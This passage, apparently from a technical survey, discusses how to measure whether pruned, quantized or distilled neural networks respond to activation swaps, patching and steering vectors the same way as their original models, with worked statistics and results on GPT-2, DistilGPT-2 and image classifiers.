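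Students should also be scored on the same pairs of inputs, because some pairs are easier than others. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reran its comparison of four algorithms on identical pairs to rule out easier pairs as the reason for the best algorithm's lead. That algorithm still scored highest, with an IIA of 0.891 against 0.777 to 0.808 for the others.

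### When a part has more effect than the whole

A learned alignment can also produce larger effects than the network does by itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare each learned swap with an unlearned swap of the whole activation at the same site. In one example, a small language model completes a movie review. Swapping the whole final activation shifts the model's preference between "great" and "terrible" exactly as much as replacing the entire review. Swapping one direction found by DAS shifts it 2.98 times as much.

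One part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has an opposing effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction contributes about 3 units and the whole contributes 1, the remainder must contribute about −2. The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so it selects directions that exclude the opposing part. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the whole-activation effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

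In another sentence, a learned direction produced about half of the full effect at a site where swapping the whole activation had no measurable effect. This shows that an experimenter can change the output from that site, but not that the network uses it. If an experimenter learns separate directions for a teacher and a student, the two directions may exaggerate the effects by different amounts, making the models look less alike than they are. This problem often doesn't show up in IIA, because a stronger push doesn't change the score once a swap has flipped the answer.

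Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of the whole-activation swap first and reporting the learned effect as a multiple of it. The comparison has to allow for information that a site shares with others, because a whole-activation swap at one word may do little until the experimenter also swaps a related word.

### KL divergence and patching recovery

Graded scores capture changes that leave the top answer in place. One is the average KL divergence between the two models' outputs after the swap:

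$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(b_j,s_j)\,\big\|\,p_S(b_j,s_j)\big)$$

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few confident mismatches can dominate the average. If 99 swaps have a divergence of 0.01 and one has 6.5, the average is 0.075, the same as if all 100 were at 0.075. As the dominoes experiment showed, KL divergence also favours students that are merely uncertain. It covers the whole vocabulary, so differences in words irrelevant to the task count too. Also reporting the divergence measured without a swap shows how much the intervention added.

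Patching recovery measures how much one part of a model contributes to an answer. In activation patching, the experimenter runs a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". A third run uses the corrupted prompt but restores one part's activation from the clean run. Let $g$ be the logit difference, the model's logit for the right answer ("Paris") minus its logit for a chosen wrong one ("Rome"). The recovery is

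$$r = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $g$ is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 0 after restoring a head, then restoring that head recovers half of the difference, so $r = 0.5$. An experimenter can compute $r$ for matching parts of the teacher and the student and compare the two values.

The ratio becomes unreliable if a model cannot do the task. On a task that requires choosing between two names, Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured an average clean logit difference of 2.942 for GPT-2 and −0.467 for DistilGPT-2, which means the student gave the wrong name a higher logit on average. If the student's corrupted value were −0.5, the denominator would be only 0.033, and a head that raised the logit difference by 0.1 would have a recovery of about 3. If the corrupted value were −0.4, the same head would have a recovery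 of about −1.5.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) instead divides by the absolute value of the gap, and replaces a gap of zero with 1. A higher score then always means a stronger preference for the right answer. But if a model does worse on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one, its clean run scores −1 instead of 1, so the average score no longer measures the share of performance recovered. Reporting the raw logit differences for both models avoids this ambiguity.

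*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends logit differences over probabilities, partly because probabilities can miss parts of the model that work against the right answer. In one test on GPT-2, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 on corrupted prompts, so no head could lower it by more than that. The probability score missed one of two heads known to hurt performance, while the logit difference detected both.

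Logit differences compare only two answers, so they can miss a swap that makes the student produce a third. A swap can also change the average logit difference a lot while leaving many answers unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a case from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) in which a swap lowered the logit difference by 123.6% on average but flipped only 54.8% of predictions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) advises using several metrics and, if they disagree, trusting the logit difference most.

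### The distribution behind a score

Pîslar and colleagues point out that IIA combines choices about how to compare two outputs, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the comparisons. They ask whether an algorithm that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading, which is impossible to tell from the percentage alone.

The choice of site can guarantee a high score. If we swap the whole final layer in both models, each model gives its answer to the source input, so the IIA equals ordinary output agreement.

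The score also depends on the choice of inputs. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting prompts about facts in GPT-2 XL. When they added random noise to the subject's representation, the most important layers appeared two to five times as influential as when they replaced the subject with another one. They prefer replacement because noise puts the model into states that didn't occur in training.

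Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes these choices part of the claim. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1 for each test. The quantity to estimate is

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

If $Y$ is 1 when the models disagree and 0 when they agree, the fidelity $1-\theta$ is the IIA over all inputs and interventions the experimenter might have drawn.

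In Asiaee's tests of reduced networks, each retained unit has a fixed probability of taking its value from the source. With 256 units, a swap probability of 0.1 changes about 26 of them, and a probability of 0.5 changes about 128. A fidelity of 0.95 at a swap probability of 0.1 therefore supports a claim only about mild interventions.

### How many swaps to run

A score from a small sample can be far from the true average. The 12.5% success rate in the carry experiment came from 8 successes in 64 problems, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 23%.

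Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for any score between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$, the average of $n$ independent tests is within $\varepsilon$ of $\theta$ if

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\ln 40 = 3.69$. A margin of 0.02 then needs $3.69 / 0.0008$, or about 4,600 tests. A margin of 0.01 needs four times as many.

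This calculation assumes that the experimenter fixes $n$ in advance. In practice, people often look at the result after 100 swaps, then after 500, and stop when it looks good. Each look is another chance for a lucky run to mislead them, so the overall risk of error exceeds 5%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, so the experimenter can stop at any time.

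A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes, giving larger sizes smaller shares. This widens the intervals, so after 4,600 tests the margin is about 0.048 instead of 0.02.

Asiaee gets narrower intervals with a betting method. For each candidate value $m$ of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with capital of 1 and bets against $m$. Each score $Y_t$ multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda_t(Y_t-m)$, where the bet $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier scores. The method rules out $m$ once the capital reaches 20. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high.

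Suppose the teacher and student agree on every swap, and the experimenter wants to rule out a disagreement rate of 10%. With the largest bet size Asiaee allows, 0.5, each agreement multiplies the capital by 1.05, so the capital exceeds 20 after 62 swaps. The simpler sequence needs 889 swaps. In 500 simulated evaluations with a check after every ten tests, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

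An experimenter may also want to concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. Suppose 10% of swaps fail under $\Pi$, but the experimenter samples so that they make up 40% of the tests, which raises the raw failure rate to 40%. To correct this, the experimenter weights each test by its probability under $\Pi$ divided by its probability under the new sampling rule. The failing swaps get a weight of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, so they contribute 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%, the original rate. Asiaee always draws some of the tests from $\Pi$, which keeps the weights from becoming very large.

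In the experiments, this targeted sampling saved little and sometimes needed more tests than ordinary sampling. To establish that one network's fidelity was below 0.70, ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests, while the better of two targeted methods needed 118. To certify that another network's fidelity was at least 0.90, ordinary sampling needed 1,217 tests, while the targeted methods needed 1,708 and 3,800.

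### Results on reduced digit networks

Asiaee tested these methods on a network that classifies handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. Asiaee reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to 64, 128 or 256 in four ways. Variance-based pruning removes the units whose activations vary least, and random pruning removes units at random. "Soft" reduction replaces removed units with learned combinations of the others. "Hard" pruning sets units to zero and deletes their outgoing connections.

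The table shows estimated fidelity at two swap probabilities, and the number of tests needed to certify a fidelity of at least 0.90 at a swap probability of 0.1.

| Method and units kept | Fidelity, swap probability 0.5 | Fidelity, swap probability 0.1 | Tests, simpler sequence | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance-based, 256 | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Soft, 256 | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
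| Random, 256 | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| Variance-based, 128 | 0.493 | 0.917 | over 10,000 | 4,725 |
| Soft, 128 | 0.483 | 0.956 | 3,393 | 131 |
| Variance-based, 64 | 0.364 | 0.633 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 |
| Soft, 64 | 0.462 | 0.929 | over 10,000 | 1,813 |

At a swap probability of 0.5, no reduced network came close to 0.90. At a swap probability of 0.1, a network pruned by variance to 256 units was certified at 0.90 after 64 tests, the same number an unreduced copy needed.

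Hard pruning never passed certification at either swap probability. Its fidelity stayed at about 0.10, the level of random guessing among ten digits, even when 384 of the 512 units were kept. Random pruning to 384 units scored 0.988 at a swap probability of 0.1. This gap probably reflects how the experiment chose or removed units, so it is weak evidence against pruning in general.

The high scores at 0.1 may be largely due to the floor. Replacing 26 of 256 units probably leaves most digits recognisable, and if so, a network that ignored the swaps would also score well. The success of random pruning fits this explanation. A certificate guarantees only the precision of an average, so it would be just as valid for a student that scored 70% by ignoring every swap. Applying the same method only to swaps that change the teacher's answer would remove this weakness.

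The choice of metric mattered only for the stronger interventions. At swap probabilities up to 0.2, the intervals for scores based on matching answers and on KL divergence overlapped. At 0.5, they did not overlap for one reduced network, which had a fidelity of 0.674 by matching answers and 0.578 by a KL score limited to the range 0 to 1.

### Differences between methods

To compare two students, Asiaee runs both on the same inputs and swaps, then averages the difference between their scores. This removes variation caused by some swaps being harder than others. At 256 units and a swap probability of 0.5, soft reduction and random pruning differed by 0.033. The simpler sequence's margin was 0.067, too wide to rule out that the two were equally good. The betting sequence's margin was 0.016, small enough to support a difference.

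An experimenter who tries many alignments and reports the best one must also allow for chance matches. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of alignments tried. For the 72 pairs of layers in the earlier example, a margin of 0.02 would then require about 10,000 tests per pair instead of 4,600.

Asiaee also measured patching recovery in GPT-2 on the task of choosing between two names, restoring circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads, and clipped each recovery to between 0 and 1. Clipping hides heads that work against the right answer and can raise the average. For example, recoveries of −0.2 and 0.2 average 0 before clipping and 0.1 after.

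Estimated recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972 for every circuit. After 2,000 tests, the simpler sequence had a margin of about 0.070, far too wide to rank the circuits. The betting margin of about 0.005 was narrow enough to distinguish the 7-head circuit (0.959) from the 13-head one (0.972). It was too wide to distinguish the circuits of 9, 11 and 13 heads from one another, or to support the apparent drop from 0.964 with 3 heads to 0.959 with 7.

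## Pruned and quantized models under intervention

Pruned and quantized models are the easiest compressed models to compare with their originals because their remaining parts keep their original positions, so the alignment between the two models is known in advance. A failed swap therefore can't be the result of a badly chosen pair of sites.

Pruning some parts of a model can change what the remaining parts do. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed the 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons with the smallest incoming weights and kept every attention head. On a task of choosing between two names, the heads that normally copy the right name into the answer now favoured the wrong one, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%. Perplexity was a poor guide to this damage. A model that had lost 30% of its heads at random had a higher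 perplexity (140.1, against 74.6) but chose the right name more often, 36.4% of the time. Both pruned models were visibly damaged, since the original's perplexity was 11.5 and Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not retrain them. The results therefore leave open whether a model can keep its accuracy and still respond differently to interventions.

### Replacing units and folding them away

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) treats pruning as an intervention on the original network. The method replaces a hidden unit with either a constant or an affine function of the kept units (a weighted sum of them plus a constant). It then folds the replacement into the next layer's weights, which leaves a smaller ordinary network. To compare the two networks, it swaps activations of the kept units in both and checks their answers against each other.

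Take a layer with two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, where the next layer computes

$$u = 2h_1 + 3h_2 + 1$$

Suppose that $h_1$ averages 1 on the sample data and $h_2$ always equals $0.1 + 0.4h_1$, so $h_2$ averages 0.5. Replacing $h_2$ with its average gives

$$u = 2h_1 + 3(0.5) + 1 = 2h_1 + 2.5$$

and replacing it with the affine rule gives

$$u = 2h_1 + 3(0.1 + 0.4h_1) + 1 = 3.2h_1 + 1.3$$

Either way, the new layer no longer takes $h_2$ as input. In general, if the next layer computes $Wh + b$ and a constant $c$ replaces unit $j$, the new layer drops the column $W_j$ and uses the bias $b' = b + cW_j$. Folding adds no error of its own, because the smaller network gives exactly the output the original would give with unit $j$ held at $c$.

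The two rules behave differently under a swap. Let $h_1$ be 1 on the base input and 3 on the source input. The swap changes only the kept unit, so in the original network $h_2$ stays at its base value of 0.5.

| Network | Base input | Source input | Base input with $h_1$ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| $h_2$ replaced by a constant | 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| $h_2$ replaced by the affine rule | 4.5 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

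The affine version is right on every ordinary input but fails the swap, because its rule changes $h_2$ when $h_1$ changes. The constant version is wrong on the source input but passes this swap, though it would fail one whose base input gives $h_2$ a value other than 0.5. A pruned network can therefore preserve its outputs by relying on a correlation between units that a swap breaks.

### Choosing which units to replace

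Asiaee estimates the damage from each replacement using the slope $g$ and curvature $\kappa$ of the loss with respect to the unit's activation. If the replacement changes the activation by $\delta$, the loss changes by approximately

$$g\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\delta^2$$

The method uses sample data to estimate the average damage from replacing each unit with a constant, then removes the units with the lowest averages. If the slope is zero and the curvature is the same for every input, the best constant is the unit's average activation and the damage is proportional to the unit's variance, so variance-based pruning is a special case of this method.

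The variant that did best under swaps, CMR-Logit, measures changes in the logits instead of the loss. Its score for unit $j$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(h_j)\,\lVert W_j \rVert^2$$

where $W_j$ contains the unit's outgoing weights. A unit that varies a lot can still have a low score if the next layer gives it little weight.

Including the outgoing weights makes the score independent of the unit's scale. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If we multiply such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network still computes the same function. But the unit's variance is now 100 times larger, so variance-based pruning may keep a unit it would otherwise have removed. The CMR-Logit score doesn't change, because the smaller outgoing weights offset the larger variance.

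Asiaee tested this by rescaling every unit in the last hidden layer by a random factor between 0.01 and 100, which left the function the network computes unchanged. Each method chose half of the units to keep, once before the rescaling and once after. Asiaee measured overlap as the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either, which is about 1/3 for two random halves. For a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 256 units in that layer, the overlap was 0.346 for variance-based pruning and 1.000 for CMR-Logit. For a 56-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, it was 0.374 for variance-based pruning, 1.000 for CMR-Logit and 0.356 for random selection. The sets of units that variance-based pruning chose before and after rescaling were therefore almost unrelated.

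The choice also affected the students. With half of the units kept, the rescaled CIFAR-10 networks pruned by CMR-Logit had an IIA 0.131 higher than those pruned by variance. But the rescaling used random factors spanning four orders of magnitude, which trained networks do not normally contain, so the test shows a flaw in the variance score but not that the flaw matters much for an ordinary network.

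### A guarantee from output distortion

After a swap, the smaller network's logits will usually differ somewhat from the original's. Asiaee proves a limit on how often this changes the answer. Let $D$ be the expected squared distance between the two networks' logits after matched swaps. Let the margin be the gap between the original network's highest logit and its second highest. If the margin is at least $\gamma$ after every swap, then

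$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2}$$

The smaller network can give a different answer only if another logit overtakes the original's top one. At least one of those two logits must then move by $\gamma/2$ or more, which makes the squared distance at least $\gamma^2/4$. If this happens in a share $q$ of swaps, $D$ is at least $q\gamma^2/4$, so $q$ is at most $4D/\gamma^2$. With $D = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 2$, at most 5% of the answers can differ, and the IIA is at least 0.95.

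The guarantee weakens quickly as the margin shrinks. With the same $D$, it falls to 0.20 at a margin of 0.5 and disappears below a margin of about 0.45. When two answers are nearly tied, a tiny change in the logits can reverse their order.

Real networks have no minimum margin, so Asiaee also gives a version that allows for near ties. For any $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - M(2\varepsilon) - \frac{D}{\varepsilon^2}$$

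where $M(2\varepsilon)$ is the share of swaps after which the margin is $2\varepsilon$ or less. If 10% of swaps leave a margin of 2 or less and $D$ is still 0.05, setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a bound of $1 - 0.10 - 0.05 = 0.85$. Near ties are probably more common after swaps than on ordinary inputs, since a layer that holds half of its values from a cat and half from a ship may support both answers.

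The experimenter also has to measure $D$ under swaps. The CMR-Logit score comes from ordinary inputs and adds up the damage from each unit separately, so it can miss errors that arise when several replacements act together. The proof uses only the two models' logits, so it would also hold for a quantized or distilled student, as long as the experimenter can run matched swaps.

### Accuracy after pruning and agreement after swaps

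Asiaee tested accuracy on DeiT-Tiny, a small image transformer that classified photographs from 100 ImageNet classes with 84.62% accuracy before pruning. Asiaee used six methods to prune the MLP in its last layer to 75%, 50% or 25% of its units, then trained every pruned model for ten more passes through the data. Every pruned model's final accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the original's. The best result, 85.30%, came from removing 75% of the units at random.

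Accuracy after this extra training therefore gives almost no information about which units a method should keep. The task was also easy for pruning, because even the heaviest pruning removed only about 4% of the model's parameters. Before the extra training, random selection, variance-based pruning and CMR-Logit had all kept accuracy above 83%. The affine version had fallen below 5%, but the extra training restored its accuracy too.

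For the swap tests, Asiaee pruned the last hidden layer of the two CIFAR classifiers and, without further training, ran 2,000 swaps per network at a swap probability of 0.5. The table gives the IIA and the KL divergence after the swaps, averaged over five runs.

| Network and units kept | IIA, CMR-Logit | IIA, variance-based | KL, CMR-Logit | KL, variance-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 75% | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
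| CIFAR-10, 50% | 0.675 | 0.666 | 0.431 | 0.447 |
| CIFAR-10, 25% | 0.483 | 0.456 | 1.034 | 1.077 |
| CIFAR-100, 75% | 0.628 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 0.369 | 0.361 | 1.842 | 1.880 |
| CIFAR-100, 25% | 0.159 | 0.152 | 3.232 | 3.224 |

CMR-Logit's lead in IIA is less than 0.01 in every row but one. On CIFAR-10 with 75% or 50% of the units kept, the lead was smaller than its variation between runs and not statistically significant. In a larger experiment on handwritten digits, with ten runs, the difference in IIA was again not significant, but CMR-Logit had a small, significant advantage of 0.031 in KL divergence with half of the units kept. Both methods clearly beat random selection, which reached IIAs of 0.723, 0.538 and 0.378 on CIFAR-10.

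The gap between accuracy and IIA is much larger than the gap between the methods. In the digit experiment, CMR-Logit cut a layer from 512 units to 256, and the smaller network still classified 98.0% of test images correctly, but it agreed with the original after only 78.2% of swaps (an IIA of 0.782). Variance-based pruning to the same size gave an IIA of 0.776. With 384 units, accuracy was almost the same, at 98.1%, but IIA was 0.952. The scores also depend on details of the set-up, since variance-based pruning to 256 units gave an IIA of only 0.689 on a similar network in the certification experiments described earlier.

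Another experiment used a task whose logic is known exactly. The network computed whether exactly one of two conditions holds, "$x_1$ and $x_2$" or "$x_3$ or $x_4$". After CMR-Logit cut its last hidden layer from 64 units to 32, the network was still right on essentially every test input, and its IIA was 0.927. With 16 units, accuracy was 98.7% and IIA was 0.814.

The affine version shows the widest gap. With half of the CIFAR-10 classifier's units kept, it classified 86% to 87% of ordinary test images correctly, but its IIA was 0.282, far below that of random selection. Asiaee suggests that affine rules can overfit the sample data. Another possible reason, illustrated by the two-unit example, is that an affine rule depends on correlations that a swap breaks. But with only 64 of the digit network's 512 units kept, affine rules raised IIA by about 0.05 compared with constants, though they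 worsened the KL divergence by about 1.2 in one setting.

Replacing one unit with a constant can also change the effect of replacing another. A variant that chose the best constant for each unit separately did worse than CMR-Logit on the CIFAR-10 classifier. Removing the units in two stages and rescoring the remaining units between stages raised the variant's IIA from 0.584 to 0.614.

A low IIA here may mean only that the pruned network has lost some copies of information that the original stored in many units, not that it uses a new algorithm. As in the earlier example with years, the original ends up with a mixture of base and source values, while the pruned network has only constants in place of the removed units. Losing those copies is still a real difference between the models, and anyone who edits the student's activations will encounter it.

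Asiaee ran swaps only on networks that had no further training after pruning. Developers usually train a pruned model further, and the DeiT-Tiny results show how completely this can restore accuracy. It is unknown whether further training also restores the original responses to swaps. The remaining units could learn to carry the lost information, or the network could learn another way to get the right answers.

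### Steering quantized models

An experimenter could run the same swaps on a quantized model, but recent studies have used steering vectors. To make one, an experimenter averages a layer's activations over texts that show some behaviour, such as positive sentiment, and subtracts the average over texts that show the opposite. The experimenter then adds a multiple $\alpha$ of this vector to the activations while the model generates text.

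The direction of such a vector seems to survive quantization better than pruning. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the direction that controls refusals in two Llama models before and after compression, and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 after quantization but only 0.34 to 0.90 after pruning. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.)

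Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured how quantized models respond to steering. They ran four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2) at three weight precisions: 16-bit, 8-bit (INT8) and 4-bit (NF4). They used steering vectors to change the sentiment of the text in one experiment and the length of the model's reasoning in another. Gemma was only in the length experiment. For each version of a model, they extracted separate vectors from that version's activations on the same pairs of texts.

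For each version, they found the steering strength that shifted sentiment by a set amount, usually half of the largest shift seen in the 16-bit model. They then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost at that strength on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They didn't use the same $\alpha$ for every version because, if quantization made a model less responsive, steering would change its behaviour less and might also do less harm to its other abilities, which would make quantization look harmless.

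The table shows how much more accuracy the quantized version lost under steering than the 16-bit version did, with 90% intervals. A negative number means the quantized version lost less accuracy.

| Model | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.1 (−3.9 to 1.6) | 1.4 (−1.6 to 4.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2 (−3.9 to 6.3) | 1.2 (−5.5 to 7.9) |
| Mistral-7B | −2.4 (−7.0 to 2.2) | −8.0 (−13.5 to −2.4) |
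| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

Bhandari and Wade decided in advance to treat differences within 3 points as equivalent. The combined 8-bit result meets that standard, while the 4-bit result is too uncertain to judge. They present both results as descriptive because their full plan called for more behaviours than they have tested so far.

Mistral's apparent advantage at 4 bits is misleading because quantization alone had already lowered its accuracy by 18 points, leaving less for steering to remove. Its accuracy without steering in the length experiment fell from 54.5% with 16-bit weights to 48.0% at 8 bits and 36.5% at 4 bits. The other three models lost between 2 and 5 points at 4 bits.

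A quantized model might need much stronger steering than the original to reach the same sentiment, even if it loses no more accuracy once there. The steering strengths are therefore more informative here than the accuracy losses. Quantized models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit strength, not consistently more or less. In the most extreme case, a quantized model needed about a quarter less steering than the original.

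The length experiment compared response curves across a range of intervention strengths. Pushing towards longer reasoning lengthened it gradually until the model reached the length limit and then failed. Pushing towards shorter reasoning cut its length by only 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the output suddenly became empty. Models began to fail at very different strengths. Qwen was stable up to an $\alpha$ of 40 in both directions, but Mistral only up to 4. Quantization broadly preserved each model's curve, including the strengths at which it failed. Similar curves are better evidence that the quantized and original models respond alike than a match at a single strength, but the experiment used only about ten prompts per strength.

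Matching effects did not work for length because the planned procedure set its target from the largest change in length, which was often the collapse to empty output. In those cases, the measurements came from a broken model. Bhandari and Wade fixed this by excluding strengths at which more than 10% of outputs failed, but they still report the length results only as a description, partly because Llama's were so unstable.

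### Using the original model's vector

Because each version had its own vector, these results cover the combined effect of extracting a vector and applying it. The quantized models' vectors were very similar to the 16-bit vector, with cosine similarities of 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits. The lowest value corresponds to an angle of about 19 degrees. But Bhandari and Wade did not test whether the original's vector works in the quantized model, which would be the closest steering experiment to applying the same intervention to both.

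Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, ran that test with two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B, steering one middle layer to make their text less toxic. Makarov used the usual single vector and several "clustered maps", which group similar activations and can push each token differently depending on which groups it is close to. Makarov built each vector or map from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. In the 4-bit models, Makarov compared a map transferred from the full-precision model with one refitted on the quantized model's own activations, using 3,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text.

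Refitting on the 4-bit model changed the single vector by 11% to 13% of its length, and changed the average push of comparable clustered maps by a similar amount. At 8 bits the change was 2% to 3%. Some of this is noise, since refitting a clustered map at full precision with a different random start or a different part of the data also changes it. The 4-bit change was two to four times as large as that noise.

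These changes had little effect on how much toxicity the maps removed. At the highest strength common to all the maps, the most effective one removed about 91% of the toxicity in each full-precision model and 88% to 92% in the quantized models, whether transferred or refitted. At 4 bits, transferring this map, the single vector, or a third map instead of refitting it never changed toxicity significantly.

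A real difference could exist even where the test found no significant one, but the 95% intervals limit its size. Transfer added at most 14% of the toxicity that remained with the single vector at full precision. For Granite at the highest common strength, that is at most 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, where toxicity without steering was 0.213. A fourth map, which ignored the sizes of the groups, did worse in several comparisons when refitted. It was unstable even at full precision, where a new random start alone changed its average push by 12% to 29%.

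The original's push therefore has nearly the same average effect on toxicity in these 4-bit models. This may not hold at equal accuracy, because Makarov did not match the models on accuracy, and 4-bit quantization alone raised Granite's toxicity by 12%. An average can also hide opposite changes on different prompts, as with the flip counts for renamed programs, so a stricter test would compare the original and the quantized model prompt by prompt.

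The pruned and quantized models were tested with different interventions, so these results do not show that quantization preserves mechanisms while pruning does not. A steering vector pushes the activations in one direction and leaves the rest of the input's information in place, whereas Asiaee's swaps replaced about half of the kept units. Running the same swaps on pruned and quantized versions of one model, matched for accuracy, would separate the effect of the compression method from that of the intervention.

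## What intervention tests found in DistilGPT-2 and similar students

Pruned and quantized models keep their parts in place, but a distilled student often has fewer layers than its teacher, so researchers must work out which parts correspond. Two studies have done this for GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2. Haskins and Adams compared how the two models continue a sequence of numbers. In a study separate from their pruning work, Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested whether two well-known GPT-2 circuits survive in the student. Both studies intervened on each model separately, by removing components or restoring their activations, and compared the results. Neither ran the matched swaps described earlier.

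L9H1 means head 1 of layer 9, counting from 0, so GPT-2's last layer is layer 11 and DistilGPT-2's is layer 5.

### Continuing a sequence of numbers

Haskins and Adams used prompts such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2 …", which place consecutive numbers among unrelated words and stop just before the next number. They measured the logit difference between the correct next number and the last number in the prompt. Over 100 prompts, it averaged 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2, so both models gave the correct number a logit well above the last number's on average.

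To find the circuit in each model, the researchers removed heads and MLPs layer by layer, replacing each one's activation with its average over corrupted prompts. They kept a component in the circuit if removing it lowered the logit difference by at least 20%. With everything outside the circuit removed, each model kept about 80% of its logit difference. With the circuit itself removed, both models gave the wrong number a slightly higher logit than the correct one.

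They then looked for heads with similar attention patterns in the two models. The table shows how much the logit difference changed when they removed each head.

| Role | Teacher head | Student head | Change in teacher | Change in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects repeated items | L1H5 | none found | −28% | – |
| Picks out the numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | −33% | −88% |
| Moves the numbers to the end of the prompt | L7H11 | L3H11 | −42% | −73% |
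| Produces the next number (successor head) | L9H1 | L4H1 | −35% | −78% |

Activation patching supported these roles. Haskins and Adams ran the models on scrambled sequences and restored one head's activation from the clean run. The teacher's L7H11 recovered about 8 times as much of the logit difference as the next best head in its layer, and the student's L3H11 recovered about 6 times as much as the next best head in its layer.

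The student depends more on each head than the teacher does, but the percentages in the table make the gap look much larger than it is, because the student starts from a lower logit difference. Removing the head that moves the numbers lowers the logit difference by about 2.5 in the teacher and 2.7 in the student. The drops are 2.1 and 2.9 for the successor heads, and 2.0 and 3.3 for the heads that pick out the numbers.

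Part of the remaining gap may come from backup heads. Patching pointed to a second teacher head, L4H10, that also picks out the numbers and probably acts as a backup for L4H4. If so, removing L4H4 alone understates how much the teacher uses the information that head carries. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) finds that the predictions of competing hypotheses about how components interact usually differ far more when several sites are changed together than when only one is. Removing both teacher heads at once would show whether the teacher relies on this step as heavily as the student does.

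Some MLPs also appear to have changed. The student's layer-4 MLP resembles the teacher's layer-9 and layer-10 MLPs, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69, and Haskins and Adams conclude that the student merged the two. They base this on similar activations and on when the right answer becomes readable in each model, not on an intervention. They do have causal evidence that the teacher's layer-8 MLP hurts performance on this task, because removing it raised the logit difference by 0.146. They found no counterpart in the student, which benefits here from not copying the teacher.

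### Dependence on single components in other pairs

Haskins and Adams repeated the removals on BERT and DistilBERT, and on Llama 3.1 8B and the pruned and distilled Minitron 4B. In each model, they removed every head and MLP one at a time and averaged the resulting percentage drops in the logit difference.

| Pair | Average drop, teacher | Average drop, student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
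| BERT and DistilBERT | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | 0.8% | 2.2% |

In all three pairs, the 95% intervals for teacher and student do not overlap. However, each student has half as many layers as its teacher, and so half as many components. If the drops added up to the same total in both models, the student's average drop would be twice the teacher's. The ratios are about 4.0 for the GPT-2 pair, 2.7 for BERT and 2.6 for Llama, so only DistilGPT-2's is far above 2.

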